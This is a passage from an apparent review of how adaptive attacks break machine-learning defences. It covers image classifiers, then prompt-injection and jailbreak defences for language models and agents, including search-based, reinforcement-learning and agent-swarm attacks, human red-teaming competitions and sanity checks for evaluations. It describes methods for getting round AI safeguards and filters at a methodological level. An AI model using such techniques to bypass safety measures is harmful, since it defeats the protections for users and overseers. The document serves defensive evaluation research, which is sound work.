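At each step, the attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction. Gao and colleagues later showed that taking many small steps can often replace this averaging.

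Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some units in each layer. Its developers tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps, estimating the gradient from ten random draws at each step, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Another defence randomly resizes each ImageNet picture and pads it with zeros. Its developers tested an attack over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials, so the result is not due to lucky random draws.

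Attacks on some defences need both techniques. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. The rebuilding involves random choices and has no usable gradient, so the attack averaged over the choices and used BPDA to approximate the gradient. The strongest defence in that group kept more than 60% accuracy in its developers' tests, but the attack reduced this to 0%.

### Attacking a detector and a classifier together

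A defence may include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker then needs one input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and simply adding the two objectives can mislead the search. Let c be the margin by which the classifier prefers a wrong label, and d the margin by which the detector accepts the input. The attack works only if both are positive. Suppose that the search finds two candidates:

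| Candidate | c | d | c + d | Smaller of c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −2 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A search that maximises the sum of the two margins keeps A, which the detector rejects, instead of B, which would have succeeded. Maximising the smaller margin selects B. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many developers had used inconsistent ones. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect search can fail, making the defence appear robust.

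Tramèr and colleagues often avoid the second term. They pick an ordinary image from another class and look for a small change to the original image that makes its internal representation nearly match that of the chosen one. If the detector and the classifier both rely on this representation, both will treat the altered image as a normal member of the other class.

Detectors can also fail against attacks that were not designed for them. Athalye and colleagues examined one that flags inputs according to their distance from neighbouring data. It missed adversarial examples on which the classifier was very confident, even when the attacker had ignored the detector.

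### Results on image classifiers

Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on masked gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy, the distance-based detector to 5% and PixelDefend to 9%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, was only partially broken and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version would have 0% accuracy, and that flaws in the replacement step interfered with their attack.

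They could not lower the claimed robustness of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. One used PGD, and the other, a variant that takes less compute, had 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget. The sample left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. It included all the rest at the conference that claimed white-box robustness, so the researchers had not picked easy targets.

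Almost no developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences to check whether these evaluations were reliable. They broke all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of a baseline model, which means those defences had added nothing. All the developers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

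The developers' usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They also leave open whether better versions of some of these ideas could work.

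*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows how much each stage of an adaptive attack contributes. The defence feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and uses the third-highest for each class instead of the average. The defence needs no adversarial training. One reason to take it seriously was that an unlimited attack aiming for "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as happens with some networks that really are robust.

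The table shows the robust accuracy that remained on 100 test images as the testers improved a PGD attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with an average during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

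Taking the better of this attack and a second one on each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax. The testers searched for adversarial examples on the simplified model and then scored them on the original. With 100 images, the final figures could easily be off by several points, but that is small compared with the fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

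The first version of this study was wrong because its attack measured the changes in each stage from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so the total change grew to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests them on the intact defence.

### Results on language models

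Nasr and colleagues published a study of twelve language-model defences at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They think developers test such defences less carefully than image researchers tested theirs a decade ago. Many developers use fixed lists of known attacks or run a general-purpose attack with a small computing budget.

All the attacks in the study repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses the results to write more. In the search version, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would not measure progress. The limit was 800 queries per scenario, but most searches levelled off after 100 to 200. A reinforcement-learning version also updates the attacking model's weights. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a system prompt that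 its developers had optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model on known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on undefended agents, so readers can work out the effect of each defence. They used 80 prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that an attacker may have altered. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls again. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

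| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
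| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, six of the seven defences lowered the search's success rate by 11 percentage points or less. PIGuard lowered it by 29 points, but the agent then completed only 39% of its tasks. Protect AI's increase on GPT-5 Mini, from 75% to 81%, could be due to chance. Its figures also leave out some scenarios, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

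Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results do not quite fit that conclusion, because Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate by 28 points, nearly four standard errors for 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well. Their search also varied a lot from run to run, which may account for part of the reduction.

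Meta SecAlign's developers made it by retraining Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama is the right baseline. The search succeeded in every scenario on Llama and in 96% of them on Meta SecAlign. The median successful attack took 14 queries on Llama and 37 on Meta SecAlign, so the defence slowed the attack but rarely prevented it.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people's combined results with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

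For each of five defences, the competition's organisers ran one scenario with the defence and once without it as a baseline, and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8% against the agent with PromptGuard. With the thinking version of the model, Protect AI's detector seemed to raise the rate from 12.8% to 32.5%.

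These increases probably don't mean that the detectors did harm. A detector can only remove attacks that would otherwise reach the model, so it shouldn't make any given text more likely to work. But the shortest successful text won a prize, so anyone who had found a working text had a reason to submit many shorter versions of it, which would raise the success rate. MELON's apparent benefit, a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, is also uncertain because different people may have submitted different texts. Comparing how many attempts each participant needed to break each version would be fairer.

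### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could design them. An agent receives the code of an image defence and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. As a baseline, the benchmark includes an attack that returns the images unchanged, which leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

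There are 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent has to run the defence in a standard form, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then extend it to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the standard form, made 22 differentiable, completed the one-step attack on 13 and completed PGD on 11, or about 21%. Defences most often survived because the agent could not get their code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take attack steps but did not work out why they failed.

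In the final version of the paper, from ICML 2025, Carlini and colleagues report higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These results are for 2025 models, and agents have since become much better at writing code.

By March 2026, coding agents could also invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly proposed, coded and tested white-box attacks on language models without human help. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including automatically tuned versions. The agents did much worse without the code of earlier, human-designed methods to build on.

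Adaptation matters even when the attacker has few attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack three others in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 7.9–16.8% of the time after 15 rounds, in which the attacker could respond to earlier replies. These figures come from the July 2026 version; the ICML abstract gives 8.3–19.0%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times as many contests, so the best attacker might have done as well with the whole budget.

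Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran sixteen attacking agents at a time, in teams of two. The agents shared notes and saw one another's best results, with up to 320 queries per scenario. They tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health measurement. Using harmless calls tests whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it refuses to cause harm.

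When weaker Gemini models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries. Against a copy of itself, it resisted 87 scenarios at 150 queries and 66 at the full budget. Developers who tested it for 150 queries with only the weaker attackers would have reported perfect resistance. Three open-weight models resisted 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external filters for these tests, so the results apply to the models alone. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with the filters on, a weaker attacker, limited to 25 queries, broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six, and an existing open-source attack broke it in two. This difference is too small to show that the new method is better.

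Kurakin and colleagues also report that human testing is close to saturation, because attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But testers replayed old attacks on these models, so the result is weak evidence of what the same people could do if they attacked the new models directly.

### How much real attackers know

Attackers outside a company rarely have its source code, unlimited queries and a cluster of GPUs, so developers can reasonably object that a test with full knowledge of the defence exaggerates the danger. They can also object that an imperfect filter still stops most attacks in practice.

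The results on MELON show most directly how much knowledge of the defence helps an attack. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it full details. The details clearly helped, but most of the success came from repeated attempts.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker much more. The attacker did not know which defence the agent used, and saw only how many times each injection succeeded. A language model with general knowledge of the types of defence in the published literature had six rounds to improve the injection text. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, these revisions raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, which removes suspicious text, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only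 from 0% to 4.6%.

Filters still gave some protection against this attacker. It succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini without any defence, and PIGuard prevented almost half of those successful attacks. However, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half. PIGuard's protection was weakest when users gave the agent the most freedom. Attacks got past it 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document listed, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and its details. In the open-ended case, an injection can look like ordinary data instead of an instruction.

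Defences that limit what the agent may do worked better in Ma and colleagues' tests. Progent, which restricts the agent's tools, let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and ordinary task completion fell by at most 7 points across the models tested. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from, was the most effective defence overall but had the largest effect on task completion on four of the five models. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their study because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, so their record of broken defences does not cover this type.

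Only some of the filters in the AgentDojo results clearly stopped unsophisticated attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time without a defence, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard, differences that chance could explain, while PIGuard stopped it every time. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack failed every time even without a defence, so a perfect score there is not evidence that a filter works. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of protection, mainly against opportunistic attackers.

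Weak defences can also delay an attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a system prompt, with ten attempts per round. The undefended model revealed its whole prompt during the first 25 rounds, while no defence broke completely in that time. A filter on users' messages failed at round 39, and the strongest prompt-based defence failed at round 277. A service that blocks users after a hundred suspicious messages could benefit from either defence, unless the attacker has many accounts. These results come from single runs, so the order of the defences is uncertain.

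The output filter in this study leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but that result is weaker evidence of its effectiveness than it appears. The filter blocked replies that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only if it found an exact secret, the bot's name or a run of words from the same prompt. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and scored zero. The scoring therefore gave the attacker no reward for getting round the filter.

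Researchers disagree about how much the time or money an attack takes should count when judging robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ranks models by attack cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated the price of a method that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates were below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI found no such method below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

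A difference of that size would discourage many real attackers, even if a well-funded one could still get through. But the estimate depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a cheaper one may exist. Attacks can also get much cheaper once someone publishes a working method, so a cost estimate, unlike a proof, needs regular retesting.

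## Checking that the attack works

An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the attack itself is weak, badly tuned or broken. Its failure is strong evidence for the defence only if it would probably have succeeded against an ineffective one. Suppose that one new defence in five works, and that the attack never breaks a working defence. If the attack breaks 95% of ineffective defences, a defence that survives it has an 83% chance of working. If the attack breaks only 10% of them, surviving it raises that chance from 20% to just 22%.

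Testers can estimate how good their attack is by running it where it has to succeed.

### Sanity tests

The guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. Some of its checks follow from logic, so they apply to any model:

- **More steps should not help the defender.** An attack with many steps could always stop after the first one, so it should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If it does worse, testers can plot the loss on a single image after each step. The loss should rise at most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.
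- **A larger perturbation budget should not lower the attack success rate.** DEEPSEC's results broke this rule.
- **White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. If an attack without gradients finds errors that gradient attacks miss, the model is probably masking its gradients, as k-WTA did. Testers should compare the attacks image by image, because similar averages can hide many such errors.
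- **Doubling the number of steps should change little.** If the success rate is still rising, the attack has not finished and measured robust accuracy is too high. With a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally level off in under 1,000 steps, but some defences have needed a million. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries.

An attack can pass all four tests and still be useless. If a defence makes every gradient zero, PGD may fail on every image regardless of the number of steps or the budget, and an equally weak black-box attack would do no better. Testers therefore also need a case where they know what the success rate should be.

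### The grey-image bound

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 is enough to defeat any classifier. Every pixel value v satisfies |v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5, so the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every image into the same grey image.

The classifier has to give that square a label. If it answers "cat", it is right only about the images that used to show cats, which make up 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. Answering at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of the ten answers add up to 1:

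robust accuracy ≤ (1/10) × Σ P(answer is class c | grey image) = 10%

If testers measure 35% at this budget, their attack has missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the images. The bound holds only if the classifier must label every input, because a defence that may reject inputs could reject the grey square.

A similar argument applies to smaller budgets. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel value, the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and the classifier can classify only one of them correctly. For handwritten digits, Carlini and colleagues rule out claims of robustness beyond an ℓ2 distance of 9, because the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than that.

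*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testers to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and extend the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so an unlimited attack that fails is faulty.

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes a defence, PAD-SMA, that should have looked suspicious on such a plot. It had kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no perturbation limit. These detectors describe a program by features that are either present or absent, but the attacks computed fractional changes and then rounded them, which made them much weaker. A new attack that works with such features succeeded 94.56% of the time without a limit, and 89.79% when it could change 50 features. Malware is harder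 to attack than images because the altered program still has to work, so even a perfect unlimited attack might not reach 100%. But a success rate below 17% was still a reason to doubt the original attacks.

### Positive controls

A very large budget makes the attacker's task easy, so success there doesn't show that the attack works at 8/255. Positive controls keep the budget the same and change the model to one that the attack should break.

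| Model under attack | What failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The undefended model | The attack has a bug or poor settings |
| The undefended model with the defence's non-differentiable step added | That step blocks the gradients |
| A defence that other researchers have already broken | The attack is weaker than existing ones |
| A model with a deliberate weakness | The attack misses errors that certainly exist |

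The undefended model is the easiest to test, and DEEPSEC's PGD attack did not pass even this control.

When a defence has several parts, it helps to test the attack on an ordinary network with only the non-differentiable step added. For example, if a defence combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training and the attack fails on an ordinary network with only the encoding added, its failure on the full defence doesn't show whether the adversarial training works. Testers should first repair the attack, for instance with BPDA.

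Developers also often make changes unrelated to security, such as adding a layer to recover lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the protective parts and attacking the remaining model. If it still looks robust, the other changes are probably obstructing the attack. Similarly, if a defence has adjustable strength, the attack should succeed when developers lower it.

Broken defences are most useful for checking that a new attack works. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that does not work on any model.

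### The binarization test

The best control would be a model that is known to be vulnerable but otherwise resembles the defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build one from most defended classifiers.

Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into a score for each class. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the final layer with a new one that has only two classes. The testers repeat these steps for each image:

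1. Make 999 altered copies of the image by random changes of up to 95% of the budget.
2. Make one more copy at the edge of the budget, by shifting every pixel value by either +ε or −ε.
3. Run the original and all the copies through the defence's feature layers.
4. Train the new final layer to answer 0 for the original and the 999 inner copies, and 1 for the edge copy. If it can't get all of them right, skip this image.
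5. Move the boundary between the two answers very close to the edge copy, so that few other inputs get the answer 1.
6. Run the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the new classifier, starting from the original image.
7. Try several hundred random changes as a comparison.

The edge copy is guaranteed to be an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and the classifier labels it differently from the original image. If the attack fails, it has missed an adversarial example that exists. The attack also goes through the same feature layers as in the real evaluation, so anything in them that blocks gradients is still there.

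The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and also measure how often random search succeeds. The attack should score far above random search, since otherwise the test is too easy to show anything. A test that is too hard may fail good attacks, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no version gives a score near 1, the attack fails the test.

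Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04, finding an adversarial example for only about one image in 25 although every image had one. The cause was batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and spread. During training, the layer calculates these statistics from the current batch of images. Afterwards it should use fixed values, but the evaluation code hadn't frozen them, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack.

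Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. They made both changes together, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from freezing the statistics alone.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the edge copy. The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an input that the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

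The other newly broken defence, a detector by Yang and colleagues, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Its developers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators of trouble to look for while an attack runs, each with a likely cause and a remedy.

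| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error | A step in the model has no usable gradient | Use BPDA |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | The model is random or its loss surface is very uneven | Average over random draws |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | The code returns the last image instead of the best one | Keep the best image |
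| The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Too few steps or a poor step size | Add steps or change their size |
| The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| An attack with no perturbation limit fails | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the objective |

Pintor and colleagues found the returned-image error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most popular attack libraries at the time. The attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-WTA, and on 33% for a defence that applies random transformations to the input.

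The indicators were tested on seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, using 100 images for each defence. Every one of these evaluations triggered at least one indicator. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks. After the remedies were applied, it fell to 9% for k-WTA and to 3% or less for the other six. No indicator was triggered by two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. Because the errors were known in advance, these results don't show how often the indicators would miss an unfamiliar error.

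Pintor and colleagues also ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks on six other defended models, most of them from RobustBench. On every model, the attacks failed on at least two of ten images even without a perturbation limit, and they conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The attacks clearly got stuck, but the result doesn't show how far robust accuracy at 8/255 would fall under a better attack. The full AutoAttack also includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

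The indicators take less computation than the binarization test, which requires a new classifier for every image, and they help identify what to fix in the attack. But they apply only to gradient attacks, while the binarization test works with any kind of attack.

### Controls for attacks on language models

Attacks on language models can also fail because of small implementation errors. GCG, a widely used gradient attack, adds a short string of text to a harmful request and keeps swapping pieces of that string until the model begins its reply with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that mishandling a single invisible space cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 28%. The error made GCG optimise for a phrase slightly different from what the model would naturally write.

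Across six versions of GCG that researchers might reasonably choose, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 47% without a system message to 85% with one particular prompt format. The five versions with a system message ranged from 71% to 85%. Developers therefore need to run the same version of the attack on the defended and undefended models.

The set phrase that GCG tries to force can make a model look more robust than it is, because the phrase is harder for GCG to force if the model would normally agree in other words. Developers can make this problem worse by training a defence on the same phrases that the attack uses. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, also held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the set phrases, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request.

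*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox that Beyer helped to develop, includes a baseline that sends the harmful request unchanged, since an attack that does no better than this adds nothing. It also tests the attack after every step, instead of only at the end, and records how much computing each attack uses.

Another of its checks guards against overestimating an attack's strength. GCG works on tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, and some token sequences can't arise from any text a user could type. An attack that relies on one would succeed only in the laboratory. Existing filters miss some of these sequences, and in the worst cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed were unusable.

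Published attacks can serve as positive controls if testers first reproduce the original result. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns attacks from papers into runnable code and includes test scripts that use each paper's settings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) replaces attack prompts whose transformations are invalid or incomplete. For example, a prompt that lost half of the request during encoding would fail against any model. The benchmark's developers caution that published success rates may not carry over to their conditions.

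Text has no equivalent of the grey image, but testers can approximate an unlimited attack by changing the numbers that represent each token inside the model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that such attacks almost always succeeded against every defence when the attacker could change these numbers freely. To compare the defences, the paper limits the attacker to a fraction of the numbers, such as 112 of the 3,584 per token in Gemma 2 9B, which gives a curve like the one for images. Success without a limit shows that the model can still produce the harmful reply and that the gradients work. However, users can't enter these numbers, so it is only weak evidence that a search over ordinary text would succeed.

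Attacks on agents can fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry them out. In *WASP*, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not finish what the attacker wanted. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". A simple control would be to give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the task even then, a failed injection is not evidence that the defence works.

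Testers also need to check the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies, and the measured attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. They recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

Even a very accurate judge can mislead when the attacker has many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The best judge in *JailMeter* (2026) was right about 97.27% of replies on its developers' own benchmark, so an error rate of this order is realistic.

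Testers can easily miss a successful attack if they judge only one reply to each prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten replies to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

### What a passed test leaves unproved

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and point out that PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not.

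Two flawed evaluations also passed the binarization test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this error because its two-class classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even with ten times as many inner copies, so the test was too easy.

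A low score doesn't show that the defence works or that the attack is useless. Four of the improved attacks that broke the thirteen defences also scored below 0.95. These four attacks refuted the developers' claims, but better attacks probably exist.

A high score shows that the attack can find an artificial error behind the defence's feature layers. The real classifier's errors may be harder to find, especially if what obstructs the attack is in the final layer, which the test replaces. Defences with an unusual final layer need a version of the test that keeps that type of layer.

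Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none. A working attack may also be the wrong kind. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines six jailbreak defences and notes that developers mostly build and test such defences against automated attacks with a recognisable pattern, like GCG's strings. GCG could pass every control in this section, and testing with it would still not show whether a defence stops harmful requests written in ordinary, fluent language.

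## Ablations and the division of credit

Many defences combine several parts, such as an input filter, a warning in the prompt and a second model that checks the reply. When the combination beats the undefended model under a working attack, something in it helps, but the comparison doesn't show which part. This matters to users because every part adds expense and delay and may cause harmless requests to be refused. Testers use ablations to find out what each part contributes: they remove or replace parts and measure the defence again.

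### Three ablation designs

Testers mostly choose between three designs:

- **Leave-one-out:** start from the full defence and remove one part at a time.
- **One part alone:** start from the undefended model and add a single part each time.
- **Full factorial:** test every combination of parts, including none and all.

The table gives invented attack success rates for three defences, each with two parts, A and B.

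| Parts in place | A does all the work | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| B only | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| A and B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Three defences each combine two parts, A and B, and cut the attack success rate from 60% to 10%. If the developers publish only that result, readers will assume that both parts help. But if A alone causes the reduction, the rate stays the same when testers add B to the undefended model or remove it from the full defence.

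The other two cases show why one simple ablation may not be enough. If two filters block the same attacks, either is enough on its own. Leave-one-out then gives neither any credit, because the remaining filter makes up for the missing one, and a developer who removed both as a result would lose all the protection. If one filter reads only text and the other only images, both are needed, since an attacker can use whichever channel is unfiltered. Testing each filter alone then makes both look useless.

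A full factorial reveals these cases as an interaction:

interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

The interaction is 0 points when A does all the work, −50 when either part is enough and +50 when both are needed.

Testing every combination of a defence's parts takes 2ᵏ measurements for k parts, which is 4 for two parts and 128 for seven. Each combination needs its own adaptive attack. Leave-one-out needs only nine measurements for seven parts, including the full defence and the undefended model.

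Some developers add the parts one after another and credit each with the improvement it brings, so the credit depends on the order. If either part alone is enough for the full improvement, the one added first gets all 50 points.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection. The developers of 16 of them had measured the parts' contributions by removing or isolating them, but only one team had tested every subset of the parts.

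### A stack in which one part does most of the work

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Their main attack searched for fluent sentences to put in front of a harmful request, and they adapted it to each safeguard. For comparison, they added the same string to every request. Each success rate comes from 300 attempts.

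| Safeguard | Adaptive fluent attack | Fixed string |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 13% |
| Classifier reading an early layer of the model | 75% | 32% |
| Filter for odd-looking text | 74% | 32% |
| Classifier reading a middle layer of the model | 73% | 29% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 0% |
| Vote over scrambled copies of the prompt | 65% | 5% |
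| Guard model | 3% | 0% |

The guard model, a language model used as a guardrail, accounts for nearly all the protection against the fluent attack. The vote gives a small but statistically clear gain, and the rates for the other five safeguards are within the margin of error of the undefended model's rate. If developers had published only the result for the full stack, all seven safeguards would have seemed to contribute.

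How much credit each component deserves also depends on the attack. The filter for improbable text stopped every attack that used the fixed string, but it did almost nothing against fluent sentences. The guard model did less well against a second adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. That attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

These results come from testing each part alone, so some of the weaker safeguards could still help in combination. The models are also old, and the proportions may differ on current ones.

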